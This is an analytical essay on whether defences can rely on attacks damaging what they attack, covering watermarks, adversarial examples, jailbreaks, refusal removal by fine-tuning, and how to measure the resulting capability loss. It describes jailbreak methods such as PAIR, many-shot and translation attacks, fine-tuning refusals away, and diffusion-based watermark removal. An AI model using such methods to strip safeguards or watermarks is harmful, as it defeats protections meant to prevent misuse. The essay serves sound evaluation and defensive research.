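# Defences that rely on attacks damaging what they attack: how to state, test and trust the argument

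## What these defences claim and how to state the claim

Attackers can remove many of the protections on digital media and artificial intelligence (AI) models, as the designers of those protections often know. Some designers therefore argue that an attack also damages what it attacks. They claim that removing a hidden watermark from a picture spoils the picture, and that retraining a language model until it stops refusing dangerous requests makes it less able. If the damage is large enough, an attacker has no reason to begin. This argument appears in work on watermarks for images and text, inputs that fool image classifiers, language models that anyone can download, and the copying of one model by another. It is as much an economic argument as a technical one, and it depends on quantities that designers do not always measure.

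In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, put a protection of this kind to a public test. It invited people to remove four candidate watermarks, which are slight changes to a recording that a device can detect and a listener should not hear. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reports that contestants received three files for each watermark: a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different song with it. They had to send back the third file with no detectable mark, sounding just as it had before. An online checker, the "oracle", told them whether they had met both conditions. The condition about sound was necessary because anybody can remove a watermark by deleting the song.

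The oracle confirmed the attacks of Craver and colleagues on all four watermarks, but it was less clear how much the attacks had damaged the music. The Register (2000) quoted contestants who understood that the oracle accepted a file only if the attack had not significantly damaged the audio, though the reporter thought SDMI was leaving the final verdict to expert listeners, its "golden ears". Craver and colleagues reported that their attacks on one watermark had passed the golden ears too. For another watermark, they expected the attacked music to sound at least as good as recordings that SDMI itself had marked, because their attack added a distortion modelled on one that a rival SDMI technology already put into the music.

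In a case like this, the marked song is the *protected object*, the thing that carries the protection and the attacker wants to use. A *removal attack* is any change that defeats the protection and is meant to keep the object useful. The *degradation loss* is the share of the object's value to the attacker that the attack destroys. The *quality judge* is the person, metric or model used to rate how good the object still is. SDMI had two, the oracle and the golden ears, which did not necessarily agree.

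### The protections

A watermark for AI-generated pictures works much like SDMI's. An encoder hides a message in the picture, and a detector looks for it later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the invisible watermark that Google adds to its AI images after generating them. By 2025 it was on more than ten billion images and video frames. Google also stamps a visible mark on its output, but in August 2026 it announced that users could switch off the visible mark while the invisible one stays (Bonk, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, 2026). Visible marks often make a picture less useful for professional and creative work, according to Ammon News' *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermark* (2026). Removing such a mark cleanly therefore makes the picture worth more to honest users and attackers alike, and removal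 damages the picture only when it is done clumsily.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that causes a machine-learning model to make an error. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, give the usual formal definition, which is the difference between a picture that a classifier labels correctly and the nearest picture that it labels as something else. If the classifier is a filter that keeps forbidden images off a website, the attacker alters an image until it gets through. Defenders hope that getting past a robust filter will require changes so large that people notice them or no longer want the image.

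Developers use refusal training to make a language model decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. A developer may also publish the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can run such an open-weight model on their own machines and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a smaller collection of examples. Fine-tuning can undo refusal training, but a defender may still claim that the retrained model is worse at the tasks the attacker cares about.

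In unlearning, the developer trains or edits a model so that it loses some particular knowledge or skill, for instance about dangerous viruses, and keeps the rest. An attacker with the weights can try to restore the knowledge, and the defender claims that it will come back incomplete or at the expense of other abilities. Finally, in distillation, someone trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company that sells access to a teacher may alter its outputs so that students learn poorly from them. The company is protecting a skill, and it hopes that a copyist who cleans up the outputs will also remove what made them useful for training.

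### Loss, cost and the outside option

In 2003, the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish published a list of ways to make a crime less attractive. Their list, reprinted in Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*, includes measures that increase the effort of an offence, increase its risks, reduce its rewards, reduce provocations or remove excuses. Degradation loss reduces the reward. Paying for computing time and spending weeks on skilled work add effort, and the chance of a lawsuit or a ban adds risk. Designers of protections may aim to reduce the reward or to increase the effort and risk. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making key attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. That is a reasonable aim, but it leaves open what condition the picture is in after an attack.

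Loss and cost also differ once an attack has succeeded. The attacker bears the cost once, but the damage stays in the object and in every copy of it. If somebody spends a month stripping the refusals out of an open-weight model and uploads the result, later users only have to download it, but they also get whatever damage the stripping did. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. A defence that relies on cost therefore has to hold against the first competent attacker who is willing to share, while one that relies on loss still gives some protection after that attacker succeeds.

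Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on what else the attacker could do. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1974) bases a theory of crime on this comparison, assuming that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on other activities. For someone considering an attack on a protected object, the *outside option* is the best thing they could use without attacking, such as an image generator that adds no watermark or a weaker open model that never refuses.

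The deterrence claim can now take the form of an inequality. Let U be what the object would be worth to the attacker with no protection in the way and no damage done. Let L be the degradation loss, as a share of U, let C be the cost of the attack, including the risk of punishment, and let B be the value of the outside option. The defence deters if, for every removal attack,

(1 − L)U − C ≤ B.

The left side is what the attacker has after the attack, minus what the attack cost. Solving for the loss gives the amount of damage that the defender has to show:

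L ≥ 1 − (B + C)/U.

Suppose a model without its refusals would be worth 100 to some attacker, an attack costs 5, and the best freely available alternative is worth 60. Then L must be at least 1 − 65/100, or 35%. A removal attack that destroys a fifth of the model's value leaves the attacker with 80 − 5 = 75, which is more than 60, so the attacker goes ahead. If someone then publishes an alternative worth 90, the required loss drops to 5%, although neither the model nor its protection has changed.

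The claim is demanding because it must hold "for every removal attack", and each attack has its own L and C. A quick, crude attack may ruin the object where a slow one barely damages it, and the attacker will choose whichever leaves the most after costs. Tests seldom cover the whole range of attacks. For example, entrants in the SDMI contest had to remove a mark. Craver and colleagues pointed out that a real pirate could instead have defeated the screening technology by repairing the part of the mark that compression damages, and that the contest ruled this out.

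The inequality also has to hold for each attacker the defender has in mind. In Becker's account, people turn to crime because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, and attackers differ from one another in the same way. A teenager, a criminal business and a government laboratory value the same model differently, pay different prices for an attack and have different alternatives.

### Two tests that can disagree

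Deterrence is only one thing that a defender might want from the damage. Someone who worries about a particular harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon, may care less about whether the attack pays than about whether the damaged object is still good enough for the purpose. If H is the level of usefulness at which the harm becomes possible, the *sufficiency test* asks whether

(1 − L)U < H

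for every removal attack. Neither the attacker's costs nor the outside option comes into it. The *deterrence test* is the earlier inequality, which asks whether the attack leaves the attacker no better off than the outside option.

The table extends the invented example, with U at 100 throughout and harm becoming possible at 80.

| Situation | B | C | L | Value that survives | Deterrence test | Sufficiency test |
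|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy damage | 60 | 5 | 35% | 65 | passes | passes |
| Moderate damage | 60 | 5 | 25% | 75 | fails | passes |
| Good alternative available | 90 | 5 | 5% | 95 | passes | fails |
| Expensive attack | 60 | 30 | 15% | 85 | passes | fails |

The pattern arises because a defence that passes the deterrence test leaves the attacker with at most B + C. If B + C is below H, what survives is too little to do the harm, so the defence also passes the sufficiency test. Once B + C reaches H, which can happen for two different reasons, passing the deterrence test no longer guarantees passing the sufficiency test.

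One reason is that the attacker already has a good alternative. With an outside option worth 90, the attacker has no motive to attack the protected model and can do the harm anyway. The developer can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the danger, but the protection deserves little credit for that. The other reason is that the attack is expensive. In the last row of the table, a cost of 30 keeps the attacker away from a model that would remain dangerous after the attack. Once somebody bears that cost and posts the result, everyone else can download a model worth 85, and the cost of the attack no longer deters them.

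In the row with moderate damage, the attack is worthwhile for the attacker, so people will carry it out, but what they get falls short of the harmful level. A record company that wants to stop copying would count this as a failure, while a biosecurity officer might accept it.

The example treats value, cost and danger as amounts on one scale, which is rarely possible in real cases. Nobody knows, for example, how many dollars a point on a biology test is worth to a terrorist. OpenAI handled this problem sensibly in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI played the attacker. They fixed the cost in advance by assuming an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They then looked only at what the model could do after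 an attack within that budget.

OpenAI used a version of each test in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It asked whether adversaries could fine-tune the larger model to the company's "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity. For biology, that level means giving novices real help in creating known threats, so this is a sufficiency test. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, which is a comparison with the outside option.

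Degradation loss had almost no effect on the answers. Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. After further training in biology, it improved on many biology tests. L was then negative relative to the model that OpenAI meant to release, so the inequality should allow for negative values. On one test the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, which is a good reason to define U as the value behind the protection.

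OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the other terms. The retrained model scored below the company's closed o3 model overall, and o3 was itself below the High level. On biology, the retrained model matched or slightly beat open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same biological training, so they probably set B too low and overstated their own model's advantage. Their comparison also held only at the time, because B rises whenever anyone releases a better open model.

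### Quality for whom

L is a loss to the attacker, but defenders tend to measure a loss to themselves, because they know their own standards best. A company that sells image generation cares about faint artefacts. Gowal and colleagues say they relied heavily on human raters because common automated quality metrics are unreliable. They also decided by hand when an altered image counts as visibly and heavily tampered with. This procedure is sensible for checking that a watermark survives ordinary editing, but an image past that point may still be useful to a propagandist whose audience will see it for two seconds on a phone.

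The right judge of quality depends on whom the attacker has to satisfy. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and has to get it past software that recognises copyrighted video. Real pirates crop the picture, put a large background around it or film a television screen. The result is terrible by the broadcaster's standards, but the viewers accept it because they want to see the fight and it is free. Gilmer and colleagues describe such viewers as colluding with the attacker. In other cases the viewer is a neutral third party, as when someone posts compromising pictures to harass the person in them, or is someone whose suspicions the attacker must not arouse.

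Numerical measures of damage also cause errors. Researchers often measure the change to an image as its pixel-by-pixel distance from the original. Gilmer and colleagues observe that moving a whole image sideways by one pixel produces a large distance but hardly any visible difference, while two images at the same distance from an original can look very different in quality. A defender who uses this distance to measure damage may therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

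Defenders usually overestimate the loss in pictures and music, but they may well underestimate it in technical advice, because an answer about chemistry can look competent and be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that telling a good bomb design from a bad one takes significant expertise, so a human rater or a second language model may give full marks to useless instructions.

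### The best attack counts, not the average

Suppose, in another invented example, that two attacks work on a set of watermarked pictures. One destroys 10% of a portrait's value and 70% of a landscape's, and the other does the reverse. If the set is half portraits and half landscapes, each attack causes an average loss of 40%, which is above the 35% that deterrence required when the outside option was worth 60. But an attacker who can tell portraits from landscapes will use the less damaging attack on each picture and lose only 10% every time.

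Researchers who test classifiers ran into this problem years ago. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) describes the two kinds of table that papers usually printed. One listed the classifier's error rate under each attack, and the other added the error rate under the worst single attack. Both understate the error rate that an attacker can cause by trying every attack on each example and keeping the best result. If a hundred attacks each fool a classifier on a different hundredth of the images, the error rate under the worst single attack is 1%, but an attacker who tries them all can raise it to 100%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends reporting the strongest attack on each example. The equivalent for degradation loss is the smallest loss among successful attacks on each object.

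Attacks on language models can differ greatly in how much they damage the model. Nikolić and colleagues found that prompts which got past refusals at similar rates reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%, so the average loss does not represent what any one attacker would face.

An attacker can pick the best result only if they can recognise it. This is easy with a picture, but a novice with eight conflicting answers about a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which is correct. For that novice, the typical loss could matter more than the smallest. A defender may use this argument, but has to make it for the attacker in question, and it fails if the attacker can ask an expert.

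Averaging over objects also hides differences between them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that a classifier's overall robust accuracy, such as 90%, contains no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. How much this matters depends on how freely the attacker can choose the object. An attacker who needs one particular watermarked picture has to accept the damage the attack does to it, while one who needs any convincing picture of a burning building can generate fifty, attack them all and keep the one that comes through best.

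Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking for hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. This cannot be true, because the more powerful attacker can always copy the weaker one. The check also works well for watermarks. If a defender reports a greater loss for attackers who know how the watermark works than for those who do not, the search for attacks was incomplete.

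### Attackers who do not mind being noticed

Much of the research on adversarial perturbations assumed that the attacker must make changes too small for people to see. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and must stay within a small fixed distance of the original. They asked which real attackers face this restriction, and sorted attackers by what they have to preserve.

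| Attacker's freedom | What has to survive | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | The given input, with no difference that a person could detect | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving change | The content of the given input, however altered it looks | The pirate stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The appearance of something genuine | People on a banned list who disguise themselves to pass face recognition while guards look on |
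| Content-constrained input | A message or function, in any form | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Free choice of input | Nothing | A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that recognises faces |

The empty place in the top row is their main finding. They looked for a product, service or system whose attackers would need a change that nobody could detect, and found no compelling example. They grant that a less noticeable attack is often better for the attacker, who can deny it more easily or use it for longer. But an attacker who prefers to go unnoticed can still use a more obvious method if the subtle one fails. A search by five people in 2018 does not prove that no such case exists, and they allow that one might emerge. Serban and colleagues came to a similar view, adding that in most cases no human supervises the algorithm at all.

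The best-known scenario in that literature was a stop sign with small alterations that a self-driving car would misread. Gilmer and colleagues reply that anyone who wants this result can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This is a very good outside option because it takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The two tests disagree most plainly here, since a classifier that resists subtle alterations may easily pass the deterrence test without making the junction any safer.

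Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The leading defence at the time withstood changes of up to 0.3 in the brightness of each pixel, where 1 is the full range. They left the digits alone and changed the background without limit. The digits remained legible, and the defence failed every time. Measured by pixel distance, the images were badly damaged, but an attacker who only needs people to read the digit lost almost nothing.

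Most of the protections in use today face attackers from the middle of the table. A person who passes off a generated picture as a news photograph needs it to look real, but nobody will compare it with the generator's original output, so differences between the two don't matter. A person who wants one particular watermarked illustration has to preserve its content. Someone who removes the refusals from a language model, like the malware author, needs the modified model to work.

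Visibility can affect the inequality. If someone is watching and would act on what they see, an obvious alteration raises the risk of getting caught, which is part of C. It can also lower the object's value if the object's use depends on people believing in it. A defender who counts visible change as a loss has to name the observer and say what that observer would do.

### Incidental and built-in loss

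Some shops fasten ink tags to clothing. According to Criminology Wiki, a tag releases permanent ink if a thief tampers with it, so the thief can neither wear the garment nor sell it. This is a *built-in loss*, because the shop chose the damage and tied it to removing the tag. Digital defences can use the same idea. A watermark designer can put the mark in the parts of a picture that people notice most, so that erasing it also erases something they would miss. Some researchers train models to fail when an attacker retrains them.

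An *incidental loss* is damage that comes from the limits of the attacker's tool rather than from the defence's design. For example, a current tool for removing watermarks may blur the fine detail of a picture because the tool is coarse. The blur may deter attackers for now, but a better tool could avoid it without undoing anything the defender built.

Incidental and built-in losses require different evidence. For an incidental loss, the defender can report what the known attacks did to the object, and the claim covers only those attacks. For a built-in loss, the defender should also explain why every way of removing the protection causes the damage. The intention to cause damage is weak evidence on its own, because an attacker may find a way to avoid it. For example, a shoplifter who gets hold of the shop's own detaching tool can remove an ink tag without staining the shirt.

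Gilmer and colleagues cite more than 18 defences against adversarial perturbations that appeared to succeed in tests and later failed. In their view, those defences had relied on standard search methods failing to find good attacks that existed all along. The losses in capability from getting past a language model's refusals also look incidental. They vary greatly between attacks on the same model, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that they shrink as models become more capable. Anyone who relies on such a loss should give the date of the measurement and list the attacks used in it.

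## Measuring what an attack costs the attacker

In 2023, researchers reported that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic got 43% of them past GPT-4's safeguards. As an example, they printed the opening of an answer about making a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated the attack and read the answers in full. Most were vacuous or incoherent, and those about explosives contained nothing a reader could act on. The earlier researchers had counted the attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse.

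A jailbreak is a prompt or other technique that gets a model past its safeguards. Souly and colleagues assembled 313 forbidden requests and tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scored 0, and any other answer got the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it was. Most of the jailbreaks scored well below the success rates their inventors published. But an attacker who tried them all and kept the best answer to each request would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model.

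A low score could mean that the model was still partly unwilling, or that the jailbreak had made it less able. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues gave the same jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. They also gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any drop in score had to come from the jailbreak itself. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most often got past refusals tended to lower the scores most.

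This showed that the damage exists, but an answer can be specific and convincing and still be wrong. Souly and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. Such easy requests can't test whether a jailbroken model can still help with a weapon that is difficult to make.

### A procedure in five steps

To put a number on the degradation loss, an evaluator should do the following in order.

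1. Measure the object with no protection in the way. This is the baseline.
2. Choose tasks that have known answers and call on the same abilities as the harmful use.
3. Apply the strongest attacks available, including attacks that work in different ways.
4. Let the attacker tune each attack for the quality of what comes out, and give the baseline the same chance.
5. Report the smallest loss as well as the mean, with the scores behind them.

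The steps also apply to other protections. For a watermarked picture, the baseline is the picture before marking, and for a copied skill, it is a student model trained on the teacher's unaltered outputs. Jailbreaks are the best worked example because Nikolić and colleagues found a way to do the first two steps properly.

### Making a model refuse harmless questions

Both of those steps are difficult with harmful questions. Few judges have the expertise to mark the answers, and outside researchers seldom have a copy of the model without its safeguards, so they cannot tell how well it would have answered without them. Nikolić and colleagues instead took harmless questions whose answers they knew, made models refuse them, and then jailbroke the models.

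The first of the three methods was to put an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before a conversation, telling the model not to answer questions on mathematics or biology. The second was to fine-tune the model on examples of refusals. In both cases, the baseline was the model without the instruction or the fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 99.6% of a set of school mathematics problems when given the instruction and 95.5% after fine-tuning.

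A model that has only just learned to refuse arithmetic may not behave like one with real safety training, so the third method used the existing refusals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers had another model rewrite the mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, with every number unchanged, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. Because odd wording can cause mistakes by itself, they also made a version about unicorns and magic potions and used Claude's answers to it as the baseline.

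They also checked that teaching a model to refuse had not made it worse in general. A small Llama model scored 83.6% on humanities and social science questions before they taught it to refuse mathematics, and 84.1% or 84.6% afterwards, depending on the method.

The *jailbreak tax* is then the share of the baseline accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy.

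The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered. Suppose the baseline is 80%, and a jailbroken model refuses 50 questions out of 100 and gets 30 of the other 50 right. Its accuracy is then 60%, so the tax is 20/80, or 25%. Leaving out refusals separates how often the attack gets an answer from how good those answers are. But an evaluator has to count the refusals to judge whether the attack is worthwhile. If the attacker can get an answer by asking again, the refusals add to the cost C. If the model goes on refusing the same questions, the attacker never gets those answers, and they belong in the loss L.

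The formula can also understate the tax, because its baseline is an average over all the questions and a jailbreak may get through mainly on the easy ones. Computing the baseline only on the questions that the jailbroken model answered would remove this error.

### What eight attacks did

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks on five benchmarks, which drew on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, 1,000 school mathematics problems and harder problems from mathematics competitions. Two attacks left the question unchanged and acted on the model, one by adding a contrary instruction and the other by fine-tuning the refusals away. A third, called many-shot, filled the prompt with examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions. Two more searched automatically for text that makes the model start to comply. The remaining three reworded the request, either by translating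 it or having another language model rewrite it until the target answered.

The largest loss of accuracy, 92%, was in mathematics. On the school problems, a rewriting attack called PAIR came close, cutting the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 91%, from 94% to about 8%. The contrary instruction did not reduce accuracy, and fine-tuning and many-shot attacks reduced it only a little. On Claude, the rewriting attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss from any attack was 26%.

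Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model and keep nearly all its ability, however much PAIR would have reduced it. It is less clear whether someone who can only send prompts can avoid that loss. Many-shot preserved the quality of the answers, but it bypassed refusal on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions when Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to refuse them. The attacker's alternative was a method that succeeded more often but produced worse answers.

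Nikolić and colleagues thought accuracy might fall more on harder problems, but they found no such pattern. PAIR removed more than 80% of the accuracy on the hardest competition problems, slightly less than on school arithmetic. The larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than the smaller ones, although *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports the opposite for later Claude models. All the models in the 2025 experiments are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still good.

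PAIR's result also shows how much the loss depends on the task. In tests by Souly and colleagues, PAIR was among the most effective jailbreaks and produced detailed answers. The most likely explanation is that a request for general advice can be reworded without losing its meaning, while a mathematics problem is ruined if the rewording drops one condition. Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this and also ran a version that told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged. Their judge also accepted only the right answer, while the one used by Souly and colleagues rewarded convincing detail. An evaluator therefore has to consider whether the harmful task is more like general advice or a mathematics problem, and many technical tasks have elements of both.

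### Tuning the attack and counting the attempts

Most jailbreaks were written to defeat a refusal, and a prompt that does this may be a poor way to get a careful answer. A real attacker would adjust it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* combined each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question, such as requesting step-by-step reasoning first, and kept the best score. No single way was best in more than about a fifth of cases, so a test that used only one would have overstated the loss of capability. The paper also kept the best score for the baseline. Otherwise, an attack might seem to cause no loss only because the evaluator had worked harder on prompting the jailbroken model than the original.

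The number of attempts needs the same care. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare careless practice here to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under a new drug against three-year survival under the old one. The difference can be large. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

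1 − (1 − p)^K,

which for p = 1% rises from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with ninety.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. An attack that rewrote the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that used a science-fiction story succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack had up to 25 attempts at each request, while the story attack had one. When each could produce at most five answers, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the story attack on 66%. The rewriting attack also had fewer separate starting points in this second comparison, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

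The smallest loss that the evaluator finds is an upper limit on what the best attacker would suffer, because somebody may know a less damaging attack that the evaluator did not try. The mean is the loss to expect for an attacker who takes a jailbreak from the internet without knowing which are good. Reporting both the smallest loss and the mean also shows readers whether the claim depends on a single attack. If seven attacks cause a 40% loss and one causes a 2% loss, anybody who relies on the loss as a defence should find out how hard that one is to use.

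### Points and percentages

A fall from 60% correct to 45% is an absolute loss of 15 percentage points and a relative loss of 25%, since 15 is a quarter of 60. Reports of "a 25% drop" often don't specify whether the drop is absolute or relative.

| Baseline | After the attack | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 15 points | 25% |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 15 points | 75% |
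| 92% | 69% | 23 points | 25% |

The relative loss is the natural estimate of L, because L is a share of the object's value, and it allows comparison between tasks of different difficulty. The absolute loss is the number of additional questions in a hundred that the attacker now gets wrong. The sufficiency test depends on how much value remains after the attack, which neither figure gives. The models in the first and last rows both lose 25%, but the last model is still better after the attack than the first was before it. Reporting only the percentage hides this difference, and the simplest remedy is to report the scores before and after the attack.

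Treating relative loss as L also assumes that value rises in proportion to accuracy, an assumption that often fails when a task has many steps. Suppose a job takes twenty steps, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 36% of the time. If an attack lowers its accuracy per step to 90%, it finishes 12% of the time. A loss of 5 percentage points per step destroys two thirds of the model's value for that job. An attacker who can check each step and ask again would lose far less.

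### Errors and how to spot them

An evaluator who counts every non-refusal as a success will miss most of the damage to the answers, and the success rate will fall sharply once someone reads them. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into four less widely used languages as an attack on three small models. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model graded the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions. They read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Souly and colleagues had already found the same bias when they compared automated scores with those of five human raters. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

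This error may also have affected one of Souly and colleagues' own results. They measured how often each jailbreak got past refusals with a phrase search, so a jailbreak that reduced a model to babble would count as both very successful and very damaging. That could explain part of the link they saw between success and damage. Nikolić and colleagues, who required an answer in a set format, found no clear link.

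Testing with weak attacks leads to the opposite mistake, overstating the loss. One warning sign is that attacks that get through equally often cause very different losses, as in the 2025 experiments, which suggests that the damage comes from the choice of attack. Another is a loss that shrinks when the evaluator rewords the prompt or allows more attempts. The test with Dolphin checks for this directly. If a jailbreak damages a model without safeguards just as much, the damage comes from the prompt rather than the safeguard, and a cleaner prompt should avoid it.

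Multiple-choice tests hide part of the loss because guessing puts a floor under the score. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. Llama 3.1 70B began at 79.2% on the biosecurity questions, so guessing alone would have limited its measured loss to 68%. The real floor may be higher. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of this test, WMDP. With that floor, a jailbreak could wipe out everything the model knew and still show a loss of only 42%. If several badly damaged models score about the same, they may have hit the floor. *Deep Ignorance* dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Subtracting the floor from both scores also helps. With a floor of 25%, the fall from 60% to 45% becomes a fall from 35 to 20, a loss of 43%.

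Such tests also leave out long practical work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes written questions about the first stage of a biological attack as saturated, meaning that models score near the top, while the help that models give over the whole chain of steps remains low and uneven. The loss measured on these questions could therefore be much smaller or larger than the loss on the practical work. The little direct evidence available suggests it is smaller. In a preliminary trial reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, jailbreaks reduced a Claude model's performance by 40% on long biology tasks and by 8% to 15% on single questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends tasks that match the separate steps of a path to harm, with a program checking what the model has produced. These tasks are harder to build than a quiz, but they avoid the guessing floor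 and don't need a judge.

When a judge is unavoidable, the evaluator has to compare it with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. The best, which splits a request into smaller questions and marks each one, agreed with the labels on 92.3% of one set of answers and 95.2% of another. The StrongREJECT instructions came second. But agreement alone can be misleading. Most answers in the second set were failures, so a judge could reach high agreement by marking most answers as failures. Another judge agreed with people on 85.5% of that set, but more than a third of the answers it marked as successful were failures according to the human labels.

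Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, shows how widely judges can disagree. Eight language models graded the same 900 answers, and the share they marked as complying with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, one small judge found no compliance but still agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time, because most of the answers were plain refusals. The small judges tended to mark harmful answers as evasive when they were framed as fiction or history. A defender using such a judge would wrongly conclude that jailbreaks ruin a model's answers. Bin Safi suggests an easy check, printing how often each judge used each label. If one judge almost never uses a label that others use often, it may be misgrading the answers.

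Human raters found more compliance than most of the automated judges did. On the first set, the raters put it at about 27%, against 16.5% for the reference judge on the same answers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar gap. A human annotator called 494 of 618 answers successful attacks, and the automated judge missed 31% of those. The judge's usual error rate is probably lower, because the sample consisted mainly of answers on which it had wavered or abstained. Human labels are also imperfect. Of the answers that Bin Safi's reference judge had called evasive, the raters agreed on fewer than half. With that much disagreement over borderline answers, a loss of a few points may only reflect a difference between judges.

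## Judging image watermarks

Image watermarks are easier to judge than jailbroken answers about chemistry, because anyone can look at a picture after an attack and see whether it is still good. Deciding what "good" means is harder, because an attack can produce a clean, convincing picture with different faces and lettering from the original. Whether that counts as damage depends on what the attacker wanted the picture for.

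### How SynthID-Image works

SynthID-Image, Google's invisible watermark, uses two neural networks: an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that scores how likely a picture is to carry it. In training, the encoder marks some pictures, and a program applies random edits such as crops and compression to both marked and unmarked ones. The decoder then has to tell the two groups apart. Training rewards correct answers but limits how different a marked picture can look from its original. The decoder also reads a hidden message, which can identify the model or customer that produced the picture. SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, stores 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

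Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs and 30 ordinary edits, including rotation, blur, added text and photo filters. They set the decoder's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The decoder detected 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of each edit varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its harshest. Combinations of several harsh edits were the most difficult, with 98.06% of pictures detected. The best of seven competing models detected 90.62% at random strengths and 83.37% at the harshest.

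These edits imitate what people do to images when they are not trying to remove a watermark. For deliberate attacks, Gowal and colleagues distinguish removing a mark, to hide where a picture came from, from forging one, to blame somebody else for it. They concentrate on attackers who have no access to the networks, and they do not promise to stop a determined attacker who has the weights.

A defender can draw a degradation claim from these results. Gowal and colleagues chose edits that left the content intact and the quality reasonable, according to human raters. If the watermark survives all of them, an attacker would need a harsher edit to destroy it, which should spoil the picture.

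The claim that removing an invisible watermark must damage the image has a weakness, because the unmarked original looked the same. An attacker who could recover that original would remove the mark with no loss of quality. Attackers do lose quality in practice, but only because they do not know exactly what the encoder changed. A better guess at the original reduces the loss.

### Noise and redrawing

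Regeneration is a way to make that guess. It usually relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The attacker adds some noise to the marked picture, then uses the model to remove it. The noise hides the faint mark before it hides the large shapes. The model then fills in fine detail typical of such pictures, and it has no information from which to redraw the mark.

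Ni, Carter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* that the amount of noise added determines how much of the original image is kept. With no noise, the original comes back unchanged, while the maximum amount makes the model generate a new picture unrelated to it. The attacker looks for a setting in between that removes the watermark but keeps the scene.

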